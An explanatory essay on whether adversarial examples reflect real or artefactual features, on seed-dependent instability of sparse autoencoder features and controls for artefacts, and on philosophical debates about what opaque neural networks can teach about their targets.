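Suppose a feature r is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and changing it would visibly alter the picture. A second feature, n, is unrelated to the animal and averages zero, but an invisible change to the picture can shift it by 2. A mixture of the two, such as f = 0.6r + 0.8n, is called a containment. For unaltered pictures of dogs, f averages 0.6, and an attack on n can lower this to −1.0. By definition, f is useful because it helps predict the animal, and non-robust because an invisible change can reverse that prediction. But r alone would predict the animal better, so a network that used r would lose nothing by ignoring f. A network might lose information by ignoring an ensemble, which combines many weak features into a useful one.

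### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial changes contain useful information. They trained an ordinary classifier and used it to alter its own training images. For each image, they chose a target class, changed the image slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it with that class. An altered image of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat" but still look like a dog to a person. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal images with their true labels.

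One version used random targets, and the other used a fixed rule that gave all images of one class the same wrong label. Both versions were run on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
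| Altered images, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% accuracy in the last row is the most informative result. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will call normal dogs cats, and its accuracy will be close to zero. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The higher accuracy means that the invisible changes carried information about the true classes of new images, and that the network often used it even though visible shapes also predicted the training labels.

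The random-target version is weaker evidence because some visible information can leak into the labels. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can shift it by 0.1. Among images randomly labelled "cat", the feature would average 0 without the attack, but the attack raises the average to 0.1, which creates a weak but correct association between the feature and the label. If a fixed rule swaps the two classes instead, the images labelled "cat" are dogs with a value of −0.9, so the association is wrong. Goh calculated in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) that leaked robust features could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a random-target experiment.

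The fixed rule also rules out containments as the explanation. An attack on the containment f would shift only the useless part n and leave r paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned f would misclassify normal images. Goh accepts that the experiment separates the two kinds of feature, but points out that the definition does not separate them.

Eric Wallace objected in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) that the new network was just copying what the first one had learned from correctly labelled images. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis. The experiment works even when the two networks have different designs, so the second must be picking up features rather than copying weights. Those features must predict the classes of new images, or the second network would do badly.

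The reply is convincing about noise. But the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiment can't distinguish patterns specific to CIFAR-10 from patterns found in images of cats and dogs generally. If most of the cat pictures had come from websites that compress images in a certain way, traces of that compression would have passed this test.

### Some adversarial examples are only bugs

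Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial examples need not contain useful features. He looked for changes that would fool one network but none of ten others trained on the same task from different random starts. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment, labelling each image as the next class in the list.

| Attack | Fools a newly trained network | True labels predicted | Shifted labels predicted |
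|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Designed to spare ten other networks | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The last two columns describe networks trained on the altered images and tested on normal ones. After the specially designed attack, the new network learned almost entirely from visible shapes and gave normal images the shifted labels. The changes made by that attack exploited a peculiarity of one network and contained almost no information about the true classes. Even after the standard attack, visible shapes had more influence than the invisible changes in this experiment. With a different limit on the size of the changes, the order reversed, and the network gave 33.2% of normal images their true labels and 27.3% the shifted ones.

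Nakkiran also built a case in which noise alone makes a network fragile. The images were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight random variation in the pixels, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule can separate black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer on almost all test images. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The images contain no fragile pattern to learn, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

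Engstrom and colleagues agree that adversarial examples can arise from such bugs, and say they never meant to blame the dataset alone. They claim that removing the bugs would not be enough, because networks would still use non-robust features that predict well.

### Do the features survive a different loss?

If non-robust features were as informative as ordinary ones, networks with other training objectives should be able to use them too. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) by building two altered versions of CIFAR-10. For each version, they adjusted images until a classifier's last hidden layer responded to them as it did to the originals. An ordinary classifier produced images with mostly non-robust features, which look like noise to people, while a classifier trained to resist attacks produced images with mostly robust features.

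They then trained networks on each version in four ways: with labels, with a contrastive loss, by restoring hidden patches, and by removing added noise. For each method, they divided the accuracy of a linear readout by its accuracy after training on normal images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust features, even though networks trained with labels did well on the non-robust features. Guessing would give a ratio of about 0.11 if the normal accuracy were 90%.

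Adversarial examples showed the same pattern. They transferred well between supervised networks of three different designs, but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive network of the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training, and that calling them real features is a mistake.

The results don't fully support that conclusion. A loss can make a network ignore a real pattern, as squared error does with a variable that affects only the spread of the outcomes. The contrastive network may likewise have ignored a pattern that predicts the class well, because the random crops and color changes used in its training destroyed that pattern. The results do show that the features depend much more on the training method than ordinary image features do. They also weaken the claim that robust features are enough to make a network robust.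 When Li and colleagues used a stronger attack, accuracy after training on the robust images fell to 0.23% for the worst of the four methods.

Robust and non-robust features may also be less distinct than either side suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. A classifier trained on data in which only non-robust features were useful scored well above chance on a test set in which only robust features were useful. This would be hard to explain if non-robust features were separate, alien patterns.

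### Superposition as a cause

Another explanation is that networks are vulnerable to attack because they store features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues suggested this in 2022, and Gorton and Lewis take it up in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). Shi and colleagues also cite work on it by Stevinson and colleagues (2026).

Simple arithmetic shows how superposition could have this effect. Suppose a layer reads "cat" along a direction that overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 100 unrelated features. Normal images activate only a few of these features, so the interference is small. An attacker who raises all 100 by just 0.1 adds

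100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

to the reading for "cat", as much as a real cat would. Each of the 100 features may be a genuine property of images, but its effect on the "cat" reading is an artefact of storage.

Interference between unrelated features doesn't easily explain the fixed-rule experiment, though. A second network trained on these images would learn to associate the 100 features with the label "cat", which wouldn't help it recognise normal cats. This training would help if the overlapping features also tended to occur with cats, which is possible because related features can have similar directions, as "Christmas" and "December" do. An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the width of a network while keeping the data the same. Vulnerability should fall as the overlaps shrink if superposition is the main cause, but much of it should remain if the cause is non-robust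 features in the data.

Adversarial examples therefore don't all belong in one category. Nakkiran's black and white images show that noise contributes to some of them, superposition would be an artefact of the method, and the fixed-rule experiment suggests that regularities in the dataset also play a role. None of these experiments has shown that a non-robust feature reflects a regularity of the phenomenon.

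### Artefacts of the reading method

A feature can also come from the tool that researchers use to read a network. Sparse autoencoders start from random values set by a seed, and Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn substantially different features when only the seed changes. The network is identical in each case, so the differences must come from the autoencoders.

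In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 directions and a different seed. They counted a feature as recurring in another autoencoder if any direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but few features were near this average. Many recurred in nearly all of them, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

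Removing the unstable features, which recurred in at most 5% of runs, did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones. The test removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for their being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, whereas stable ones more often responded to phrases and groups of related meanings. A language model given only written descriptions of the features classified them as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

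Although the unstable features rarely recurred one by one, together they occupied similar regions of the activation space in different runs. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one autoencoder describes a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses

(−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (2, 2, −1)/3

The highest similarity between any two directions, one from each list, is 0.67, so no feature recurs by the 0.7 rule. But each list can describe every point in the space exactly. In such a case, only the individual directions are artefacts of the seed, not the space they share.

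However, the shared region in GPT-2 is large. The unstable features' effective number of dimensions was about 59% to 65% of the layer's. Two random regions of that size would overlap a lot, so some of the agreement would occur by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that a classifier trained to pick out the unstable directions in one autoencoder worked almost as well on another, which is better evidence that the region is distinctive.

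### More data and different settings

Some instability may come from training autoencoders on too little data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. They paired each autoencoder's directions one to one with the reference's, separately for the encoder and the decoder. A feature counted as matched only if both pairings agreed and both similarities were above 0.7. The table shows results for two types of autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B.

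| Tokens | Matched, BatchTopK | Matched, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The smaller autoencoder runs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features will recur. The weaker matches could also pair features that seemed unrelated. In one pair with moderate similarity, the feature learned from 5 million tokens seemed to concern medical topics such as cancer, and its counterpart in the reference seemed to concern mathematical expressions and code.

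Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the features should converge if the runs share the same objective, their losses approach the same long-run average, training finds the lowest loss, and only one set of features achieves it. More data can't make the last condition true. In the three-dimensional example, if both lists of directions gave the same loss, the list a run learned would still depend on the seed after any number of tokens.

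The study also can't show how well autoencoders with different seeds would agree, because it compares each one with a single reference. In two of the three example pairs, the matched features have the same position in both lists of directions. With thousands of possible positions, this would be very unlikely unless the autoencoders started from the same random values, which may have raised the agreement.

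Agreement also depends on the autoencoder's settings. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on squared weights to autoencoders for the small model Pythia-70M. By a similarly strict test, the share of working features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also eliminated most features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one setting. The number of recurring features would therefore have risen only from at most about 330 to about 600. The researchers suspect that a smaller autoencoder without the penalty would give similar results. A higher percentage may thus mean that the autoencoder has dropped its unstable features, some of which might have been worth keeping.

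### Random networks and shuffled labels

Another way to look for artefacts is to apply the same method to an untrained network. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and still obtained features with plausible automatic descriptions. This is probably because even random weights pass on information about the input, so an autoencoder can find a direction for "Paris" in a network that has learned nothing.

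Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used a trained network and restricted the autoencoder instead. Shi and colleagues note that the restricted autoencoder still scored nearly as well as an unrestricted one, even though its directions stayed close to their random start. If a trained autoencoder scores 0.80 on a test and a barely trained one scores 0.78, only the difference of 0.02 is evidence that training found better directions. The controls show that a plausible description and a good score are not enough to rule out an artefact. They don't prove that the features of trained networks are artefacts, since the tests may be too easy.

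The corresponding control for the network itself is to shuffle the labels. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels fitted every training label but did no better than guessing on new images. On ImageNet, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on 1.2 million images with random labels from 1,000 classes. Training took only slightly longer than with the true labels, and networks could even fit labels to images made of random pixels.

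The paper also proves that a network with one hidden layer can fit any labels for n different inputs, each with d values, using only 2n + d parameters. One way is to turn each input x into a single number a · x and give each example its own unit:

f(x) = Σ vⱼ · max(0, a · x − bⱼ)

Suppose a network converts three examples to the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the thresholds bⱼ are 0, 1 and 2. To produce the labels 1, 0 and 1, the output weights must be 1, −2 and 2. If the third label changes to 0, the third weight changes from 2 to 1. Each weight is set in turn to fit the next label, whether or not the labels mean anything. For the 395 students, each described by 31 input variables, 821 parameters would be enough to memorise any set of grades, provided no two students have identical inputs. The network that predicted their grades has more than twice as many weights.

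Shuffled labels can also serve as a control for a particular feature. If an edge detector appears in a network trained on shuffled labels, the true labels aren't needed to produce it. It may still reflect a regularity in the images, because photographs contain edges regardless of label. If a feature appears only with the true labels, it depends on a relationship between images and labels, but so could a detector for a hospital mark that correlates with the labels.

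### Choosing a test for artefacts

Each test can rule out some explanations and leaves others open.

| Test | Can rule out | Can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence across seeds | An accident of one run | An artefact of the shared design, loss or data |
| Recurrence across losses and architectures | An artefact of one loss or design | A bias they all share, or a regularity of one dataset |
| Untrained network as a control | A result that needs no training | An artefact that arises during training |
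| Shuffled labels as a control | A result that needs no true labels | A shortcut that predicts the true labels |
| Data from a new source | A regularity of one dataset | A shortcut present in both sources |
| Intervention in the world | A pattern with no effect on the outcome | An effect that occurs only under the conditions of the experiment |

Buckner recommends triangulation, which sociologists use when none of their methods is fully reliable. Researchers apply several methods to the same question and place more trust in answers that recur. This helps more when the methods are more independent. Suppose a real feature always recurs, while an artefact has a one-in-five chance of recurring in each new run. If the runs are independent, five recurrences favour a real feature by 5⁵, or 3,125 to 1. If the artefact instead comes from a bias that has a one-in-five chance of affecting all the runs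 and otherwise affects none, any number of recurrences favours a real feature by only 5 to 1.

Methods that share a bias can therefore produce the same artefact. All 96 autoencoders in the study by Gerasimov and colleagues used the same rule for keeping activations sparse. If that rule favours a single direction for "red circle" over separate ones for colour and shape, the combined direction may recur with every seed. Comparing autoencoders with different rules would be a better check, but Buckner notes that researchers who don't know which settings produce an artefact also don't know which ones to vary.

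A feature that doesn't recur across training runs or hold up on new data isn't necessarily an artefact. Networks trained on modular addition can use waves of different frequencies depending on the random seed, but the waves all reflect the same arithmetic. A pattern that was a real sign of disease in the training data may also fail on data from a new source because the patients or equipment are different.

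Buckner's last test is to change something in the world. Treating his migraine aura would not have changed the forest, which is one way to tell that the aura wasn't part of it. He applies the same idea to networks that predict how proteins fold. These networks may rely on complicated patterns spread along the whole molecule. If chemists could use such a pattern to produce a particular fold, this would be strong evidence that the pattern is more than an artefact.

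The test is too strict to apply to every feature, as Buckner acknowledges. A falling barometer predicts a storm because air pressure and storms really are related, even though turning the needle by hand doesn't bring one. Experiments on the network also can't replace experiments on the world. If removing a unit makes a network worse at recognising pneumonia, the network was using whatever the unit responds to, which could be fluid in the lungs or the name of the hospital.

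## What can an unreadable network tell us about the world?

Scientists who train a network on exam grades or weather records usually want to learn about students or the weather. They can learn about students from the straight-line model of grades by reading a coefficient. Philosophers of science disagree about whether scientists can learn anything comparable from a network with unreadable weights.

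### Do the weights have any content?

As Beisbart explains in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Florian Boge argued in 2022 that a network's variables and parameters lack content about the system that scientists use it to predict. On this view, the network's meaning comes from how people understand its inputs and outputs. For example, the small network that reports whether exactly one of two inputs is 1 would have the same weights whether its inputs stood for switches, statements or coins.

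The meaning of the coefficient in the straight-line model also depends on labels, since 0.77 would mean something else if the columns held heights and ages. Once we label the columns, we know what that number means, but labelling the 31 inputs and the output of the grades network doesn't tell us what any of its weights means.

*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) reaches a milder conclusion. A network does represent its target, the part of the world it is about, because its inputs and outputs stand for things people have measured. How finely it does so remains open. Duede's scale runs from models like linear regression, in which nearly every element corresponds to something in the target, to highly idealised models like the lattice gas, which physicists used to model flowing liquids and gases on a flat grid in discrete time steps. The lattice gas captures large-scale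 patterns of flow, but anyone who took the grid for a description of what fluids consist of would draw false conclusions. Duede places networks at the idealised end of the scale.

Duede argues that we have no good reason to believe that units and weights correspond to individual aspects of the target, but doesn't rule out that some do. Duede discusses a network that predicts the energy involved in forming a material from its elements. Its first layer seemed to group elements by their position in the periodic table, and later layers seemed to respond to interactions between elements. The researchers concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that each layer only transforms the one before it, so a later layer represents the earlier layer rather than the elements, much as a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting.

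The comparison is only partly convincing, because a photograph of an accurate painting can still show where the trees stand. Duede accepts that information can carry over this way but cites adversarial examples as evidence that networks don't preserve it reliably.

A better argument is that the contents of units are unstable. If every unit helps to represent everything, adding one training example, changing the number of epochs or repeating the training changes what each unit contributes. This appears to hold for most units, since Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 1% to 5% of the units in GPT-2 models had close counterparts in copies trained with other seeds. But the contents of units are less arbitrary than this argument implies, because curve detectors recur in several image networks, and networks that learn modular addition can use the same kind of wave at different frequencies.

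### Evidence from outside the network

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people can learn from a model without knowing how it works inside. The main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coins lie on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated, even though the rule doesn't require most of a coin's neighbours to be of its own kind.

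To learn from this model, we need evidence that real people move for similar reasons, but we don't need to know which programming language it was written in or whether it ran on a computer at all. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty. While link uncertainty is high, the model shows only how segregation could arise, not why it did in any actual city. Researchers found limited evidence for Schelling's mechanism about 20 years later.

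Sullivan applies the same reasoning to networks such as Deep Patient, which predicts illnesses including schizophrenia and severe diabetes from medical records. In later work, Sullivan describes opacity as largely an external problem of connecting the model to its target. The relevant facts about the model's internals are which higher-level features it relies on, not the details of its calculations.

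The comparison with Schelling's model has a weakness, because researchers know the rule that matters in that model and lack only the details of its implementation, whereas in a network they don't know the rule either. Beisbart adds that even strong evidence that a network tracks correlations accurately doesn't provide an explanation. Unless researchers at least know which entries in a medical record led to a prediction, they don't understand why the patient is ill. Sullivan's requirement that researchers identify higher-level features partly meets this objection, but it also means that they have to make some of the network readable.

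Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, also questions the comparison and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which usually means models that fit observations without describing what produces them.

### What an explanation requires

According to Beisbart, scientists who want to understand why a network's prediction is true need an explanation that is correct in its main respects, for example one that cites a law, a cause or a mechanism. They must also accept the explanation for good reasons and be able to reason with it, for instance about what would have happened under slightly different conditions.

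Someone who has only trained and run a network usually doesn't get that far. Suppose a network predicts a thunderstorm. Its user can say only that the air had a certain temperature and pressure this morning, that the weather changes as the network's function describes, and that a storm will therefore follow. The function may contain a law of nature, but running it doesn't show whether it does.

A conventional weather simulation can also be too complicated for anyone to follow. But its programmers built in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, so they know that the simulation contains an explanation. Beisbart thus agrees with Sullivan that complexity alone isn't the obstacle. Scientists lack a description of what the network does in terms of the weather rather than units and weights.

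Researchers have occasionally found such a description. Lemos and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system, then searched for a formula that matched part of its calculation and found Newton's law of gravitation. Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out", because they had designed the network so that its connections stood for forces between pairs of bodies, and had built in Newton's second and third laws.

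### Theory built into the design

What Beisbart treats as a limitation can also be a reason for confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval argues that a network can represent its target if its designers build in what they know about it. A generic network does not represent its target, because scientists only read off its prediction and infer that the same is true of the world.

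Researchers can reason through the parts of Schelling's model, unlike those of a neural network, because its coins stand for residents and its empty squares for houses. Kieval therefore rejects the comparison between networks and such simple models. Methods that interpret a network after training don't remove this difference, because they mainly explain what the network does, not the phenomenon it models.

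Under a lower standard, a model would represent something whenever people use it to draw conclusions about that thing. Generic networks would meet this standard, but Kieval worries that it would make the idea of representation trivial.

Kieval suggests looking at the network's design instead. The design of AlphaFold2, a network that predicts how proteins fold, reflects the triangle inequality. If one amino acid is 3 units from a second, and the second is 4 units from a third, the first and third can't be more than 7 units apart. This doesn't reveal what any weight means, but Kieval thinks that constraints that fit the problem give scientists some reason, though not a conclusive one, to believe the network has learned real structure.

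The strength of this reason depends on the constraint. The triangle inequality holds for any three points in space, including those in a wrongly folded protein, so enforcing it rules out impossible structures but still allows incorrect ones. Similarly, a network for chest scans could be designed around sound anatomy and still rely on the hospital's mark.

Networks can also predict well without much theory. Beisbart cites weather networks that Weyn and colleagues (2021) built using almost no scientific knowledge about the weather, and which still came close to matching a leading conventional model. Kieval can accept this result, since Kieval's claim is about how much reason we have to trust what a network has learned, not whether it predicts accurately. But the result shows that a network's accuracy is no evidence that its design reflects the right theory.

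### Questioning the whole network

Freiesleben and colleagues propose treating the whole network as one function instead of looking for meaning in single weights. A property descriptor is a procedure that takes this function and returns an answer to a question about the world. They illustrate this with the Portuguese school data.

They begin with a precise question: what mathematics grade should we expect from a student if we know only the Portuguese grade? Next, they check whether an ideal network could answer it. For squared error, the best predictor m gives the average mathematics grade for students with a particular combination of all 31 input variables. The question concerns only one of these variables, so they average over the others:

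answer for grade p = average of m(x) over students with Portuguese grade p

Suppose three quarters of the students with a 12 in Portuguese have never failed a class, and m predicts a mathematics grade of 11 for them and 7 for the rest. The answer for grade 12 is then 0.75 × 11 + 0.25 × 7 = 10.

A question about how widely grades scatter would fail this check, because squared error rewards only accurate averages.

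The descriptor in this example is the conditional partial dependence plot, a curve that shows the answer for every Portuguese grade. "Conditional" means that the average for grade 12 uses the mix of students who get a 12. An ordinary partial dependence plot sets every student's Portuguese grade to 12 and averages the predictions over the whole school. If half of all students had failed a class, the ordinary plot would give 9 in the example instead of 10. It can also include unrealistic combinations, such as a top grade in Portuguese with a long record of failed classes. Such cases can be useful for checking how a network behaves, but not for learning about students.

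A good descriptor must also be continuous, so that a network close to the ideal one gives an answer close to the true one.

To estimate the curve from limited data, Freiesleben and colleagues made six copies of the records and changed the Portuguese grades by 1, −1, 2, −2, 3 or −3 points. They justified this by noting that students' performance varies from day to day and that teachers grade inconsistently. For each grade, they averaged the network's predictions over all records with that grade:

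estimate for grade i = (1/nᵢ) Σ m̂(x)

where m̂ is the trained network and nᵢ is the number of records with grade i. The estimate for grade 12 thus includes students whose recorded grades were anywhere from 9 to 15. This makes the curve smoother, but it could also blur real differences between these students. The curve suggests that mathematics grades depend strongly on Portuguese grades only between about 8 and 17, whereas the straight line assumes the same slope everywhere.

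### How certain is the curve?

The curve would be different with other students or another trained network. Freiesleben and colleagues calculate a 95% interval around each point:

estimate ± t · √variance

where t is a multiplier, usually about 2. One version of the interval keeps the network fixed and covers only the uncertainty from averaging over a limited number of students. The other also covers the variation between networks trained on different samples. Most of the uncertainty came from training. The wider intervals are still narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, but outside this range, where the data are sparse, the true value could be far from the estimate.

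The intervals that include variation from training assume that the learning method, averaged over many possible training sets, produces the ideal predictor. This is a strong assumption, and nobody can test it on the available data. Early stopping can violate it by leaving weak weights too small on average. Retraining on new samples would then give values clustered around the wrong number, so the interval could be narrow and still miss the true value. Strong weight decay could cause the same problem. Freiesleben and colleagues also drew their samples from the existing records, which can make the variation look smaller than it is.

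For the school data, one could average the students' actual mathematics grades at each Portuguese grade without using a network, so the example explains the method but doesn't show a need for one. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend using networks in this way when inputs are easy to collect but outcomes are hard to measure or haven't happened yet. The network can then fill gaps between the cases with known outcomes.

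### Associations, and only where there are data

The curve doesn't show whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve mathematics grades. If ambitious students work harder in both subjects, the two grades will rise together even if tutoring in one has no effect on the other. Freiesleben and colleagues note that a partial dependence plot can estimate a causal effect under certain conditions, but checking these conditions requires causal knowledge that the network doesn't provide.

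Beisbart discusses a climate study that shows how such knowledge can help. Knüsel and Baumberger (2020) examined a model, though not a neural network, that predicts the Earth's average surface temperature. The model reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included human influence on the climate. This suggests that human influence is a cause of the warming, but only if no other cause missing from the inputs changed at the same time. Ruling out such a cause takes considerable prior knowledge of the climate.

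The answers also apply only to the population that the data represent. For the network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, a descriptor could correctly indicate that images from Mount Sinai in those data were more likely to show pneumonia, but this wouldn't help doctors elsewhere. If training produced an artefact in Buckner's sense, the descriptor would reproduce it too.

Images add another difficulty because their inputs are pixels rather than labeled variables like the Portuguese grades in the school data. Before researchers can ask about fluid in the lungs on an X-ray, they need a reliable way to translate that concept into pixels, and Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that such translations are notoriously hard to find.

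### What would change these verdicts?

Parameter decomposition, which rewrites a network's weights as a sum of simpler parts, challenges the claim that weights have no content. In the small language model, some parts respond to "princess" and another raises the probability of "her". These parts capture a real regularity in text, which is a language model's target. This counts against Boge if the claim is that weights cannot carry such content, but not if it is only that people have to supply the interpretation, since the researchers recognised the parts from what they already knew about English. A harder test would be to decompose a network trained on proteins, find an unknown relationship, and confirm it in the laboratory.

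Duede's standard is higher, because a fine-grained model needs an interpretation for most of its elements. The parts that mattered for each token reproduced the small language model's predictions only roughly, and different decompositions of the model agreed only moderately. These results bring the network closer to being a fine-grained model in Duede's sense, but don't make it one. This conclusion should change if separately trained networks turn out to consist of largely the same parts, and those parts have clear meanings and account for most of what the networks can do.

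Decompositions could also undermine Kieval's doubts about interpreting networks after training, if scientists learned to reason with the parts as they do with Schelling's coins. Researchers could test the claim about design separately by comparing generic and theory-based networks that do equally well on familiar data, then trying both on data from new sources. If the theory-based networks did no better on the new data, their design would be a weak reason to trust them.

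Sullivan's position would be hard to defend if evidence linking networks to their targets kept accumulating but nobody understood those targets any better. Weather forecasting may be such a case, since some networks now predict better than conventional models but don't show why a particular storm formed.

For Beisbart, the most damaging counterexample would be a network that contained a new and correct explanation without anyone having built explanatory knowledge into it. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied comes close, because they found that it used a trigonometric method for modular addition that they had not designed into it. But the trigonometry was already familiar, and the method explains how the network adds, not why a sum has a particular answer.

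The proposal by Freiesleben and colleagues is the easiest to test. Researchers could generate artificial student records from a known relationship, train networks on many such samples, and count how often the 95% intervals contain the true curve. If the intervals from networks trained with early stopping or weight decay missed the curve much more than 5% of the time, the intervals for real students would be too narrow as well.
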